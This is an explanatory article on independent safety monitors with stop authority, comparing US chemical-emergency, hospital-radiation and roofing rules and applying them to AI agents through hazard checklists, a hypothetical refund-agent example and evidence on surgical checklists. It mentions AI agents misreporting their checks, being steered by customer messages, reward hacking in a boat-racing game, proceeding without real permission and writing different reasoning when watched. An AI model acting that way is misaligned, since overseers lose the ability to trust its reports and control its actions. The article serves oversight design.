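# Independent safety monitors with authority to stop AI systems

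## What a safety monitor with stop authority is

A safety monitor is a person or team that watches an activity for hazards and can halt it, but does not run it. US safety rules provide for some form of this role at chemical emergencies, in hospitals that use radioactive material and, with weaker powers, on certain roofs. A newer question is whether the role could work for artificial intelligence (AI). Organisations now give AI systems jobs that take many actions to finish, and the people who start such a system may be the only ones watching it.

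The role has five parts. The hazard checklist is the written list of conditions the monitor must look for, and the survey is the monitor's inspection of the system and its records for those conditions. The reporting line connects the monitor to someone who can correct any hazards found in the survey. Stop authority is the power to halt an activity without first asking the people who run it to agree. Independence depends on who appoints and pays the monitor, and on whether the monitor has a stake in the work continuing. An organisation can have only some of these parts, and the US rules differ a good deal in which ones they guarantee.

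### The safety official at a chemical emergency

Suppose a tank car of chlorine derails beside a factory and starts to leak. Under *29 CFR § 1910.120* in the Code of Federal Regulations (2020), the US rule on hazardous-waste operations and emergency response, the most senior responder on the scene takes command. At first that may be the officer on the first fire engine to arrive, who hands over command as more senior responders reach the site. The incident commander must identify the substances present, choose the operations, make sure that protective equipment suits the hazard, keep unneeded people out of the danger area, and coordinate all communication among the responders.

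The commander must also designate a safety official who knows the operations under way to identify and evaluate hazards and give direction on safety. When the official judges that an activity is immediately dangerous to life or health, or involves imminent danger, the official may "alter, suspend, or terminate" it. The text does not require the official to get the commander's consent first. The official must then immediately tell the commander what needs correcting, because the commander directs the people who will fix the problem.

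ISHN, a trade publication for safety professionals, describes this as authority to override the commander's decisions. The rule does not use the word "override", and it contains no procedure for a commander who disagrees and wants work to resume. The word is more useful for the opposite case, in which someone else decides to continue despite the monitor's stop or objection.

The official need not be independent of the commander. The Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) enforces the rule, and its inspectors follow a directive, *CPL 02 02 073*, that lets commanders name themselves as safety official, particularly in smaller responses. In that case, inspectors may not cite the employer for failing to designate a competent safety official. They must, however, cite an employer whose safety official lacks the authority to suspend operations in imminent danger. OSHA is therefore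 stricter about the power to stop work than about having a separate person hold it, probably because a small crew may have nobody to spare. But a commander who is also the safety official can only halt his or her own decisions, and so does not meet the definition of a safety monitor.

The directive sets a stricter standard for competence. The official's training and experience should match the hazards that workers would face in a reasonably anticipated worst case. A professional safety certificate can help show this, but inspectors should not treat it as an absolute test.

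### The radiation safety officer in a hospital

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) licenses hospitals and clinics to use radioactive material on patients. Under the NRC's *Authority and responsibilities for the radiation protection program*, a rule that the commission amended in 2018, the management of each licensed organisation must appoint a radiation safety officer. The officer agrees in writing to take responsibility for carrying out the radiation protection programme. Management must set down the officer's authority and duties in writing too, and must provide enough authority, time, resources and organisational freedom for the officer to do four things:

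- identify radiation safety problems;
- initiate, recommend or provide corrective actions;
- stop unsafe operations;
- verify that the corrective actions have taken place.

This is a standing post with broader powers than those of the safety official at a spill. The officer may stop unsafe operations even when the danger is not imminent. The officer also has explicit power to verify corrections, which the emergency-response rule does not mention. Verification matters because a stop usually ends with somebody's promise to fix something, and without a later check the monitor can't know whether it was fixed.

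Other provisions keep the post distinct from the rest of the organisation. The officer may delegate tasks to associate officers, but not the authority or the responsibility. A temporary replacement must hold the qualifications for the post and may serve for up to 60 days a year. A hospital with two or more of certain types of use of radioactive material must also set up a radiation safety committee. Its membership includes an authorised user of each type (usually a physician), the officer, a representative of the nursing service, and a manager who is neither an authorised user nor the officer. There, the officer can raise problems in front of at least one manager who does not use the material.

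Much of the officer's work is checking that people follow approved procedures and regulations, using instruments to detect what nobody can see or feel. The post is not fully independent, because management appoints the officer and this section of the regulations does not forbid the officer from also treating patients with the material.

### The safety monitor on a roof

Roofing is a clear example of the watching part of a monitor's job. OSHA (2012) confirmed in a letter to an engineer that an employer may use a safety monitor as the only protection against falls on a low-slope roof no more than 50 feet wide. The employer need not first show that guardrails, nets or harnesses are infeasible, and no minimum distance from the edge applies.

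Because so much depends on one person, the detailed requirements concern that person's position and attention. They are in section 1926.502(h) of the eCFR, the government's online edition of its regulations, and OSHA's *Frequently Asked Questions* lists the main ones. The monitor must be competent to recognise fall hazards and have no other responsibilities that could distract them from monitoring. They must also be on the same surface as the roofer, within sight, and close enough to speak.

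The employer must also keep the area simple enough for the monitor to watch. Mechanical equipment may not operate where a safety monitor is protecting roofers, and workers who aren't part of the job must stay out.

The regulation requires a "safety monitor" to warn a roofer who seems unaware of a fall hazard or is acting unsafely. Employers must direct workers in controlled access zones, the restricted areas near an open edge, to comply promptly with these warnings. The paragraph does not explicitly give the monitor power to stop the job, so the position only partly matches that of a monitor with stop authority.

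Monitoring can also lapse without anyone deciding to end it, as the Occupational Safety and Health Review Commission's decision in *Secretary of Labor v. Elmer W. Davis, Inc* illustrates. In April 2021 a roofing company sent two experienced men to repair seams on a roof in Rochester, New York, about 15 feet above the ground. The foreman made himself the safety monitor while his colleague did the repair. Company rules barred a monitor from any other activity, and the safety director had gone over fall protection with the men three days earlier. At some point the foreman took the trowel and began scooping cement onto the roof for his colleague to spread.

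An OSHA officer happened to drive past and stopped to photograph the two men for about ten minutes. One photograph shows the foreman bent over a bucket near the open edge, with his hood up and his back to both the edge and the colleague he had agreed to watch. The men had been on the roof for no more than half an hour, and the colleague later explained that "before we knew it, we were all the way to the edge".

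The judge found that the government had proved a violation, because the roofing work could have distracted the foreman from monitoring. He then vacated the citation because the company could not have foreseen the misconduct. The company had clear rules, trained its staff every year, inspected its sites and regularly disciplined people who broke them. Both men received a one-week suspension.

Nobody fell, and a single case spotted from a passing car does not show how often monitors drift in this way. The case is still worth attention because the company had a good written programme and its foreman knew the rule, yet he ended up working as a second roofer. Helping was the natural thing to do, and the only other person on the roof was glad of the help, or at least did not object.

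### The three roles compared

| | Safety official at a chemical emergency | Radiation safety officer in a hospital | Safety monitor on a roof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Looks for | Any hazard in the emergency operations | Radiation safety problems and departures from approved procedures | Fall hazards, and roofers who are unaware of them or act unsafely |
| How | Evaluates the operations under way, with knowledge of how they work | Checks work against procedures and regulations, then verifies corrections | Watches from the same surface, within sight and speaking distance |
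| Reports to | The incident commander, at once | Management, which appoints the officer; also sits on the safety committee where there is one | The roofer, by voice; the paragraph names nobody higher up |
| Can stop | Activities that are immediately dangerous to life or health or pose imminent danger | Unsafe operations | Nothing explicitly; issues warnings |
| May also run the work? | Yes, the commander may take the post | The section contains no ban | No other duties that could distract |

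The roofing rule, which gives the monitor the least power, is the strictest about divided attention. The two rules that grant a real power to stop let the holder have an interest in continuing. None of these rules secures all five parts. They also include little about a hazard checklist and rely mostly on a competent person on site to recognise hazards.

### Roles that resemble a safety monitor

An auditor examines an organisation's records and practices, usually at intervals or after the fact, and writes up the findings. Auditors may be more independent than any of the three officials in the table. But an auditor who finds a serious hazard has to persuade someone else to stop the work, and the harm may already have happened.

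A pre-release evaluator tests an AI system before a company releases it, and the results may affect whether the release goes ahead. A monitor starts work after this testing, at about the point when the system begins handling real data with real permissions. Some evaluators work more closely with the company. Embedded evaluators, for example, are outside assessors who work inside an AI company with some access to its staff and systems, but this access does not in itself give them the power to stop anything.

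Operators, who run an AI system day to day and can change or restart it, often have a stop button. They know the system well and can act quickly, but they also want the task finished, and every stop interrupts their own work. The foreman in Rochester was in a similar position, since he was in charge of both the repair and watching it.

Finally, some employers let every worker stop a job that looks unsafe, but this gives nobody the specific duty to look for danger. *The Stop Work Authority*, an undated post by an emergency-response practitioner, objects to using such a policy at emergencies that already have a safety officer. In one emergency response, the company responsible had told everyone involved that they could stop work. The post warns that repeated stops over minor matters cause confusion and delay and make safety look like a nuisance. It gives no counts, so it is best read as one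 professional's opinion. The point about duty is still sound, because a hospital that told every nurse to stop unsafe treatments would also need someone to check the radiation levels.

### The role in an AI deployment

Deployment means putting an AI system to work. The users are often customers, but a company can also use a model it built for its own engineering or research. This is called internal deployment, and it can begin before any customer has access. Many of the harder monitoring problems concern agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task through many actions, such as running code or using websites. The main record of an agent's work is the transcript, which contains its instructions and other inputs, the text it wrote and the actions it took. It may also include the chain of thought, which is the reasoning text a model writes before it answers or acts.

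For example, a company might use an agent to move customer records from an old database to a new one overnight. The operators write the instructions, give the agent access to both databases and restart it when it crashes. A safety monitor would be outside that team. The monitor's checklist might cover the agent opening a system the task does not require, deleting records without a backup, or claiming to have run a check it never ran. For the survey, the monitor would read the transcript and compare it with the databases' logs, because the agent's summary of its work could be wrong. If the monitor found a deletion without a backup, it would cut off the agent's access and then tell the operators and the manager responsible for the data.

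The conditions in the roofing rule carry over to this case fairly directly. Being within sight corresponds to reading the transcript while the agent is working, rather than a summary the next morning. Being close enough to speak corresponds to having a way to interrupt the agent immediately. The ban on other duties rules out an engineer who needs the migration done by morning. As a counterpart to the ban on machinery, the company could limit what the agent can access so that one person has a reasonable chance of following it. The emergency rule adds the requirement to know the operations, because someone who has never seen a normal migration cannot tell a routine deletion from an alarming one.

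The physical setting helps a roofing monitor in ways that software does not. A roofer works at human speed, and a person near an edge is easy to recognise. An AI agent can act faster than anyone can read, and many copies can run at the same time. Some agent failures are also silent, producing no error message and leaving output that looks normal.

Proposals for AI have tended to address one part of the role at a time. In its guideline for designing trustworthy AI, the German research institute Fraunhofer IAIS asks developers to work out in advance when they would have to shut down a live application, completely or in part. The scenarios include bodily injury, property damage, and violations of personal rights, such as discrimination that the developer cannot correct immediately. For each scenario, the developer should document the reason for the shutdown, who carries it out and how, and what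 will make up for the outage. The developer should also compare the costs of shutting down with the damage that might result from leaving the application on. A companion requirement covers the technical means of switching off single functions as well as the whole application.

This is useful preparation for a stop, and it covers what happens to the people who depend on the activity in more detail than the three US rules do. But neither requirement makes someone outside the operating team responsible for noticing when a stop is needed. In online discussions of AI safety, people have also suggested that leading AI companies adopt the every-worker stop policy, which would let many people call a stop but would not assign anyone to watch for the need.

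Few organisations that build or use AI appear to have the whole role. They may well have its parts in separate places, such as a security team that can cut off access, an evaluation team that knows the hazards, and an audit department that reports to the board. Combining these parts is harder than it looks on an organisation chart, because the person who sees a problem has to find the person who can act on it.

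### Effectiveness as a chain

For a monitor to prevent a particular harm, several things have to go right in order. The hazard must be on the checklist, or the monitor must be able to recognise it without one (call this event L). The monitor must observe the hazard when it arises (O) and judge it correctly (J). The monitor must report it (R). And someone must stop the activity in time (S). The probability that monitoring works against that hazard is

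P(works) = P(L) × P(O | L) × P(J | L, O) × P(R | L, O, J) × P(S | L, O, J, R)

where the vertical bar means "given that". The second factor, for instance, is the probability that the monitor observes the hazard given that it is one the monitor would recognise. Because each factor assumes that the earlier steps have succeeded, the multiplication is valid even when the steps affect one another.

If each of the five factors is 0.9, their product is 0.59, so a monitor who is good at everything would still miss about four hazards in ten. If one factor falls to 0.3 while the others stay at 0.9, the product is 0.20. These numbers are illustrative, not measured.

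The arithmetic gives some guidance on where to spend effort. The overall chance of success can't be higher than that of the weakest step. If one step is at 0.3 and the other four are at 0.9, perfecting those four raises the overall chance from 0.20 to only 0.30, while raising the weak step to 0.9 brings it to 0.59. For a 90 per cent chance of success overall, five equally reliable steps would each have to succeed about 98 per cent of the time.

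The foreman on the roof in Rochester knew what a fall hazard was, so the first step was sound. Observation failed because he was looking into a bucket, and a stronger power to stop the job would have made no difference during those minutes. For the agent that migrates customer records, a different step could fail. The monitor might see the deletion in the transcript and mistake it for routine cleaning, or it might judge the deletion correctly at two in the morning and send a message that nobody reads until eight.

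Stop authority can remove only the last of these failures. When the monitor has to ask somebody else to act, the stop depends on the report getting through. The safety official at a chemical emergency can halt the activity first and inform the commander immediately afterwards, so the stop no longer depends on the report. With the other four steps at 0.9, removing the report from the sequence raises the result from 0.59 to 0.66. The report still matters for correcting the cause.

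A second monitor can help if the two do not always miss the same hazards. If each has a 0.3 chance of observing a hazard and their misses are independent, there is a 0.51 chance that at least one will observe it. The gain will be smaller if the monitors are two people reading the same incomplete transcript, because they will tend to miss the same things.

The formula does not count false alarms. A monitor who halted every task at the first doubt could score close to 1 while making the system useless. To judge whether its monitor is effective, an organisation also has to count the stops made when there was no hazard and assess the losses each one caused.

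## The hazard checklist

Hardly anyone has spent years watching AI agents make payments, so whoever writes a hazard checklist for such an agent has to work out in advance what could go wrong and how it would appear in the records. A competent monitor on a roof can manage without a written list, because people have centuries of experience with falls from roofs.

### From a system to a list

The work starts with a description of the system's purpose, the other systems it can reach, the people who give it instructions, and the people its mistakes would hurt. The next step is hazard analysis, a methodical search for ways the system could cause harm.

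One common method is failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), which hospitals adopted from the aerospace and car industries. *Failure mode and effects analysis outputs* (Shebl, Franklin and Barber, 2012) sets out its steps. A team from several disciplines draws a flowchart of a risky process and lists what could fail at each step, why, and with what effect. The team scores each failure, usually from 1 to 10, for severity, probability and difficulty of detection. It multiplies the three scores to get a risk priority number, then recommends ways to reduce the risk.

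Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) begins with the losses an organisation wants to avoid. The analyst works back to the hazards that could lead to those losses, then to the unsafe actions that could create the hazards, and writes constraints to prevent those actions. In *Who Analyses the Analyser?*, Tetteh, Shrestha and colleagues (2026) explain that STPA suits software because most accidents in complex systems start with unsafe interactions between parts that each work as designed. The analyst considers four ways each action could be unsafe: the system fails to take it when it should; takes it when doing so is unsafe; takes it too early, too late or in the wrong order; or stops it too soon or continues it too long.

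The writer has to turn the hazards from either method into checklist items. Each item needs a condition that the monitor can observe, a threshold and an action. For example, one hazard is "The agent pays a refund that is not due". A log doesn't show whether a refund was due, so the condition could be a refund with no matching order in the order database. The threshold is one case, and the action is to hold the payment and tell the support manager.

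Past failures can suggest hazards for the checklist. *The Fallacy of AI Functionality* (Raji, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) categorizes 283 cases from 2012 to 2021 in which AI or other data-driven systems caused harm because they did not work. Some systems were given impossible tasks. Others had engineering faults, broke down under real conditions, or could not do what their sellers claimed. Most of the cases predate today's agents, so they are more useful as prompts than as a complete list.

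Shebl and colleagues also tested how well FMEA anticipates real failures. Two hospital teams in England analysed the use of two antibiotics, and the researchers compared the results with 22 incidents that staff had reported over three years. The teams had listed the type of failure involved in 13 of the incidents. Seven of the nine they missed were omitted doses, the most commonly reported failure. The numbers are small and staff do not report every incident. Still, people who imagine failures may tend to think of harmful actions and overlook harmful omissions, which the first STPA question helps to correct.

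The scores also need care because they are rankings. An 8 is worse than a 4 but not twice as bad, so multiplying scores has no sound mathematical meaning. In *Evaluation of failure modes and effect analysis for routine risk assessment*, a study of lung radiotherapy at a British centre, giving patients unnecessary breathing coaching scored 5 × 8 × 10 = 400. Overriding a failed dose check scored only 9 × 4 × 10 = 360, although staff considered it far more severe. Before staff met to agree on scores, their individual scores had also differed by more than five points on half of the 34 failures. A severe hazard should therefore stay on the list even if its product is modest.

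### A checklist for a refund agent

A hypothetical online shop that sells kitchen equipment uses an AI agent to read customers' emails, look up their orders, check whether returned goods have reached the warehouse, and pay refunds of up to $200. Larger refunds need a person's approval. The agent works day and night, and anyone can write to it, including people seeking refunds for goods they never bought. The shop wants to avoid losing money, keeping money it owes customers, exposing their data, and being unable to explain where a payment went.

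The main action to analyse is paying a refund. If the agent fails to pay, a customer who returned a pan keeps waiting. If it pays when it shouldn't, the shop loses the money. It may also pay before the goods arrive, or pay twice because the payment service was slow to confirm the first attempt. The question about whether an action continues too long does not apply to a single payment. The analyst should write that down, as the tool built by Tetteh and colleagues requires, so that a later reader knows the question was not forgotten.

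The double payment shows how a hazard becomes a checklist item. It may be a silent failure, because each payment looks normal by itself, but the monitor can compare the total refunded on an order with the price the customer paid. A single over-refunded order is enough reason to block further payments on that order and check the rest of the day's refunds for the same fault.

The full list might look like this. The sums and time limits are invented, and a real shop would need to set them from its own records.

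| Item | Evidence | Threshold | Response | How checked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permissions beyond the task | Account settings against the approved list | Any extra permission | Remove it; halt the agent if it has used it | Directly |
| Unlogged actions | Payment service's records against the transcript | One payment missing from the transcript | Halt all payments | Directly |
| Payments above the limit | Payment service's running total and approval records | $2,000 in an hour, or one refund over $200 without approval | Halt payments and call the finance manager | Directly |
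| Overpaid order | Refunds against the price paid | One order | Block the order and check the day's other refunds | Directly |
| Overdue refunds | Warehouse returns with no matching refund | Ten returns older than five days | Have a person pay them; ask operators to find the cause | Directly |
| Contact with unapproved outside systems | Network log | One connection to an address off the approved list | Cut the agent's network access | Directly |
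| Unreviewed change of model, instructions or tools | Version records | Any change | Pause the agent until the monitor has reviewed the checklist | Directly |
| Claims of checks that never happened | Agent's messages against its lookups | Two in a daily sample of 50 conversations | Require a person's approval for every refund | Inferred |
| Customer messages that steer the agent | Transcript before an improper payment | One payment that seems to follow a customer's instructions over shop policy | Hold the payment and search for similar messages | Inferred |
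| Anything unexplained | Transcript and all logs | An action that neither monitor nor operators can explain within 30 minutes | Suspend that kind of action | Inferred |

The direct checks depend on good records. A monitor with only the transcript could never find an action missing from it, so the check also needs a second record that the agent cannot alter. The checks will still miss any action that appears in neither record. Where good records exist, software can compare them for every payment, which matters because a person has time to read only some of the conversations.

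The inferred items require interpretation. Suppose the agent tells a customer, "I have confirmed this with our warehouse." The lookup log can show that the agent never opened the warehouse record, but someone must judge whether the sentence claimed that it had. Similarly, if the agent makes a payment after receiving a pushy email, it may have done so because of the email or because it misread the refund policy. Two careful monitors could disagree about these cases, so the first response is usually narrower than a full halt.

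### What checklists achieved in surgery

The best-known evidence for checklists comes from operating rooms. Haynes, Weiser and colleagues (2009), in *A Surgical Safety Checklist to Reduce Morbidity and Mortality*, introduced a 19-item list at eight hospitals in cities from Seattle to Ifakara, Tanzania. Surgical teams went through it aloud before anaesthesia, before the first incision and before the patient left the operating room. The checks included the patient's identity, the timing of antibiotics and the count of sponges and needles. Deaths fell from 1.5 per cent of the 3,733 patients studied before the list was introduced to 0.8 per cent of the 3,955 studied afterwards, and complications fell from 11.0 to 7.0 per cent.

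The study had no comparison group of hospitals working without the list over the same months, so anything else that changed could have contributed to the results. The researchers kept the study under a year to limit the influence of general improvements in surgery, and they found no shift in the mix of patients that could explain the results. They could not rule out the Hawthorne effect, in which people work better because they know they are being studied, although having an observer in the operating room made no difference to the findings. The hospitals also adopted the list together with team introductions and briefings, and three of them changed where they gave antibiotics.

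Results from individual hospitals suggest that the list worked in more than one way. At one site, staff already carried out all six measured safety steps for 94 per cent of patients. That share did not change, yet complications fell from 11.6 to 7.0 per cent, so the briefings, the extra attention or chance must account for the fall. At another, correct use of antibiotics rose from 30 to 96 per cent of patients and surgical wound infections fell from 20.5 to 3.6 per cent, so that one item on the list may well explain much of the improvement.

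Other good results came from intensive care, where catheter infections fell from 7.7 to 1.4 per 1,000 catheter-days under a programme led by Peter Pronovost, according to The Incidental Economist's *Why didn’t checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?* From July 2010, Ontario required its hospitals to report publicly how often they used a surgical checklist. *Introduction of Surgical Safety Checklists in Ontario, Canada* (Urbach, Govindarajan and colleagues, 2014) compared the three months before adoption with three months after it at 101 hospitals, covering more than 200,000 procedures. Deaths fell from 0.71 to 0.65 per cent and complications from 3.86 to 3.82 per cent, but neither change was statistically significant.

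A study of that size would almost certainly have detected a halving of deaths. But its confidence interval runs from a 20 per cent fall in the odds of death to a 3 per cent rise, so a modest benefit remains possible. There was also less harm to prevent in Ontario, where about 60 per cent of the procedures did not involve a hospital stay and a fifth were eye operations. Ontario's complication figures came from administrative records, which are less reliable than the data that trained collectors gathered for the 2009 study.

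Hospitals may also have ticked the boxes without doing the checks. Their self-reported compliance was at least 98 per cent, and the province required no formal team training. In an editorial excerpted in The Hospitalist's *Self-reported ‘100%’ compliance unlikely*, Dr Leape of Harvard doubted the figures. Urbach and colleagues cite a Dutch hospital where staff fully completed a mandatory checklist in only 39 per cent of operations. Deaths fell only among patients whose checklist was complete, although staff may have skipped items most often for patients who were already in danger.

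Critics in a response published by Longwoods objected to the Ontario study's method and feared that the study would harm patients by discouraging use of the checklist. They had a stake in the dispute, since one had helped introduce the checklist across Canada and two had worked on the 2009 study.

The studies suggest that a checklist helps when it changes what people do, for example by adding a step they used to skip or by getting them to talk. Telling people to use one, and then hearing that they all do, is weak evidence that their behavior has changed. The findings transfer only loosely to a safety monitor, because surgical teams check their own work. Even so, the kitchen shop should not judge its monitor by the share of boxes ticked. It could instead plant a harmless test case, such as a dummy refund that is missing from the transcript, and see whether the monitor reports it.

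### Hazards that nobody listed

A monitor who uses the list conscientiously may still miss a hazard that the list's writers never thought of. The usual remedy is an open item, like the last row of the refund checklist. The surgical list has several, including a final discussion of "key concerns" for the patient's recovery. Haynes and colleagues could not measure how well teams carried out their briefings and debriefings, so their study does not show how much the open items helped.

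Suppose the refund agent starts looking up the orders of customers who have not written to the shop. It has permission to read orders, it logs every lookup, and no money moves. None of the nine specific items applies. The open item lets the monitor suspend the lookups until somebody can explain them, without first proving that they do harm.

This works only if the monitor notices the lookups after hours of searching for nine other things. People who concentrate on one target often fail to see another. In one experiment, 83 per cent of radiologists searching chest scans for nodules failed to report an image of a gorilla in the scans.

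Shin (2026), in *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models*, found a similar pattern in AI models. This matters if a monitor uses a model to help read transcripts. Each of 64 invented radiology cases contained a lung nodule and a separate, dangerous finding. When asked for all significant findings, four models reported the dangerous one almost every time. When asked for a detailed work-up of the nodule, they reported it in 8 to 53 per cent of cases, depending on the model. In a further test of 24 scenarios, a separate reviewer given an open question recovered every finding the first answer had left out.

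Shin's paper is a single-author preprint with synthetic cases, and one leading model in the wider set of tests kept reporting the dangers even when the request was narrow. Shin also did not test a list that ends with an open question. The result still suggests handling the open question in a separate reading, ideally by someone who has not just worked through the rest of the list. This takes more time and will probably raise more false alarms.

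An open item is also the easiest one to tick without looking. The 30-minute threshold helps a little, because the monitor has to name an action and ask for an explanation. If the box reads "nothing unusual" every day for six months, a manager can't tell whether nothing unusual happened or the monitor wasn't paying attention. Planted test cases would also help, provided that some match nothing on the list.

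### Who writes the list, and how long it lasts

Operators know the system best, so they must help write the checklist, but they may prefer a short one. At the shop, they might leave out overdue refunds because the item would expose their backlog, or set the hourly limit so high that the agent could never reach it.

*Testing Failure Mode and Effect Analysis*, a study in a children's hospital, shows that whether a hazard is analyzed can depend on the person in charge. Over six months, staff proposed 19 topics for analysis and completed eight. Seven analyses were not done for lack of time, and three because the person in charge of the unit or process considered them unnecessary. Those three refusals may have been reasonable, but nobody else could overrule them. A simple safeguard is to let the monitor add items to the checklist without the operators' consent and to require a written reason whenever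 somebody removes one.

A good checklist can also go out of date suddenly. If the shop replaces the model behind its agent, the new model may handle twice as many emails and trigger the hourly limit when nothing is wrong. Or it may be able to write and run its own database queries, which no item on the old list covers. The refund checklist therefore includes any unreviewed change of model, instructions or tools. The tool from Tetteh and colleagues stores the model version and settings with every analysis, and a checklist could similarly state which system it was written for.

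### Hazard analyses drafted by AI

Repeating a hazard analysis for each new model takes a lot of work. *From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) applied STPA to machine-learning products with the help of language models, and covered dozens of stakeholders, hundreds of possible losses and thousands of hazards. The paper describes the method as overwhelming without technical support, but also warns against relying too much on language models. For example, an engineer who starts from an AI draft may anchor on it, checking what is in it and never thinking of what it left out.

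The drafts have been uneven. *The Competence Shadow* (Siddique, 2026) summarises several evaluations. In one, 64 per cent of the responses contained useful information. In another, four leading models produced valid scenarios between 19 and 37 per cent of the time. In a third, experts had to correct about half of the unsafe actions that ChatGPT-4 listed. Newer models may do better, but Tetteh and colleagues point to faults that a reviewer could still miss, such as safety standards that do not exist and constraints too vague to test.

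Siddique also offers a mathematical model of anchoring. Suppose an engineer working alone would find 85 per cent of the hazards and the AI would find 65 per cent. An engineer who starts from the AI's draft thinks of fewer kinds of hazard, spends most of the time checking the draft, and drops some findings because the AI did not have them. Siddique assumes that these effects leave 0.8 × 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.168 of the engineer's normal ability to find what the AI missed. Managers, impressed by the speed of the draft, also cut the available time to 60 per cent. The share of hazards found is then

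0.65 + 0.35 × (0.168 × 0.6 × 0.85) = 0.68

which is worse than the engineer alone. If the engineer finishes an independent analysis first and only then asks the AI for gaps, the model gives 0.90.

These inputs are illustrations, as Siddique acknowledges, and nobody measured them in safety work. The comparison is also uneven, because it cuts the time only when the AI goes first. With the same cut in both cases, the human-first result drops to about 0.67 and its advantage disappears. With full time in both cases, the result is 0.70 when the AI goes first and 0.90 when the engineer does. So even within the model, going first helps the engineer only if managers leave enough time to do it properly.

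Measured evidence comes from related tasks. Broccia, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *Human-AI Collaboration in Requirements Engineering*, had 34 students inspect software requirements for flaws such as ambiguity and contradiction, once with ChatGPT and once without. With ChatGPT, the students detected flaws less accurately and were not significantly faster. Those who used it in the first session also improved less by the second. But the students were novices using older models, and the experiment cannot show whether they anchored on ChatGPT's answers or simply received bad advice.

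Experts in a pathology experiment were harder to sway. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), they estimated how much of a tissue sample was tumour before seeing the AI's estimate. Across 560 assessments, they changed a correct judgement to a wrong one 38 times, or about 7 per cent, and the AI's advice corrected them 29 times. This is reassuring about experts who form a view first, but the pathologists could see when the AI's estimate differed from their own. An engineer reading a draft that omits a hazard has no such disagreement to notice.

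The effort of adding a hazard probably matters as well. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's wrong suggestions when a correction took extra work. To add a hazard to a long, tidy draft, an engineer has to describe the hazard, find evidence for it and choose a threshold.

Siddique calls for controlled studies of anchoring in hazard analysis itself. In the meantime, the kitchen shop could guard against anchoring by having the monitor and someone from finance spend an afternoon writing their own hazard list before they open the AI's. If the shop keeps both lists, it can check after each incident which one included the hazard.

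## Failures that are hard to see

A checklist does not help a monitor who looks at a listed hazard and sees nothing wrong. On a roof, this should seldom happen to an attentive monitor, because a worker near an open edge looks different from one in the middle. But an AI system can fail while its output looks normal. A refund agent that has read the wrong customer's order writes the same polite, confident email as one that has read the right order.

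*The Second Performer* (Ko, 2026) makes this objection in terms of workplace safety. Ko, who manages health and safety in manufacturing, argues that human failures tend to leave signs, such as shortcuts, workarounds, or a worker's unease just before an accident. An AI system feels no unease and keeps pursuing whatever goal it has. Ko's example is an AI that learned to play a boat-racing game by driving in tight circles and hitting the same bonus targets. It never finished the race, but its score broke records, so a manager who saw only the score would have thought it was winning.

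AI systems do sometimes pause when the situation is unclear, though Ko claims they never do. In September 2026 OpenAI released its model GPT-6 Astra with a system card, a report on its safety tests. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, had given Astra simulated hacking challenges with limits on what it could attack. The model asked the user's permission for certain actions 81 per cent of the time, but 27 per cent of the time it went ahead after receiving only automated replies. A monitor can therefore use such requests but can't rely on them.

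To state the objection precisely, it helps to ask when a sign is useful. A sign tells the monitor something only if it is more common when the system has failed than when it has not. The likelihood ratio measures this:

LR = P(sign | failure) / P(sign | no failure)

The odds of a failure after seeing the sign are the odds beforehand multiplied by this ratio. Suppose 1 refund in 100 is wrong. Nearly all the agent's emails sound confident, whether the refund is right or wrong, so the ratio for a confident tone is about 1 and the monitor learns almost nothing from it. Suppose also that 90 per cent of wrong refunds conflict with the order database, but only 1 per cent of correct ones do. The ratio is then 90, the odds rise from 1:99 to 90:99, and the chance that a conflicting refund is wrong is about 48 per cent.

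The objection is that the most visible features of AI output often have a ratio close to 1. Better signs may still exist elsewhere, and some AI failures are easy to see. Raji and colleagues mention a facial recognition pilot by New York's transit authority that had a reported error rate of 100 per cent, and the authority went ahead with the programme anyway.

### What a radiation meter does

Radiation is invisible too, but a hospital's radiation safety officer can measure it with a meter and has dose limits that indicate when to act. The officer can rely on the meter because it responds to the radiation itself and technicians can check it against a source of known strength. Measuring the radiation also doesn't change how much the source emits.

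Some AI hazards can be detected with instruments that are almost as good. The refund agent's checklist already uses two of them, the payment service's running total and the network log. Both record the event itself, and the agent doesn't write either one. The shop can test them by making a dummy payment or connection.

Error rates are harder to measure than radiation because somebody has to find out the correct answer for each case. Measuring the agent's aims is harder still. The closest thing to a direct measurement is often the agent's chain of thought, but the agent writes that text itself and might write something different when it knows it is being monitored.

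Most of these hazards also have no accepted equivalent of a dose limit. OpenAI grades misaligned behaviour, meaning behaviour that its users or developers did not intend, on a scale from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would probably not anticipate and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 covers behaviour that is part of a broader misaligned plan. A monitor could use this scale to set thresholds, but the grades depend on another AI model's interpretation of behaviour. Every level 4 grade so far has been a false alarm or the result of an artificial test of the monitor.

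### Three Mile Island

A roof is an unusually easy workplace to watch, but people in an industrial plant can misjudge its condition even when surrounded by instruments. This happened at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979. Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026) describe the accident in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*. A relief valve in the reactor system stuck open, and the operators faced confusing and partly contradictory readings. They could not work out the reactor's condition in time, so they made important decisions based on a wrong picture of it, and part of the core melted. Their training had covered the anomalies that the industry expected, but not this combination of them.

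Barkett and colleagues blame a culture in which staff had handled years of small anomalies with informal workarounds instead of reporting them. Other scholars put more weight on the plant's complexity. On either account, the operators could not tell from their readings what was happening.

The accident weakens the claim that AI is unique in hiding its failures, but it should not reassure an AI monitor, because it shows that more instruments are not enough if nobody can work out what their readings mean together. Relying on a single instrument is also dangerous. Barkett and colleagues also discuss the Boeing 737 MAX, whose flight-control software used one sensor to measure the angle of the wings to the oncoming air. In two crashes, in 2018 and 2019, the software repeatedly pushed the nose down in response to faulty sensor data.

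This supports the refund checklist's strict response to a payment missing from the transcript. Picking the more plausible record and moving on would be a mistake, because the disagreement between the records may be the only sign of the fault.

### Fluent error

A fluent error is a false statement in well-written, confident language. A monitor who reads only the output sees nothing unusual. To catch the error, the monitor has to check the statement against an outside source.

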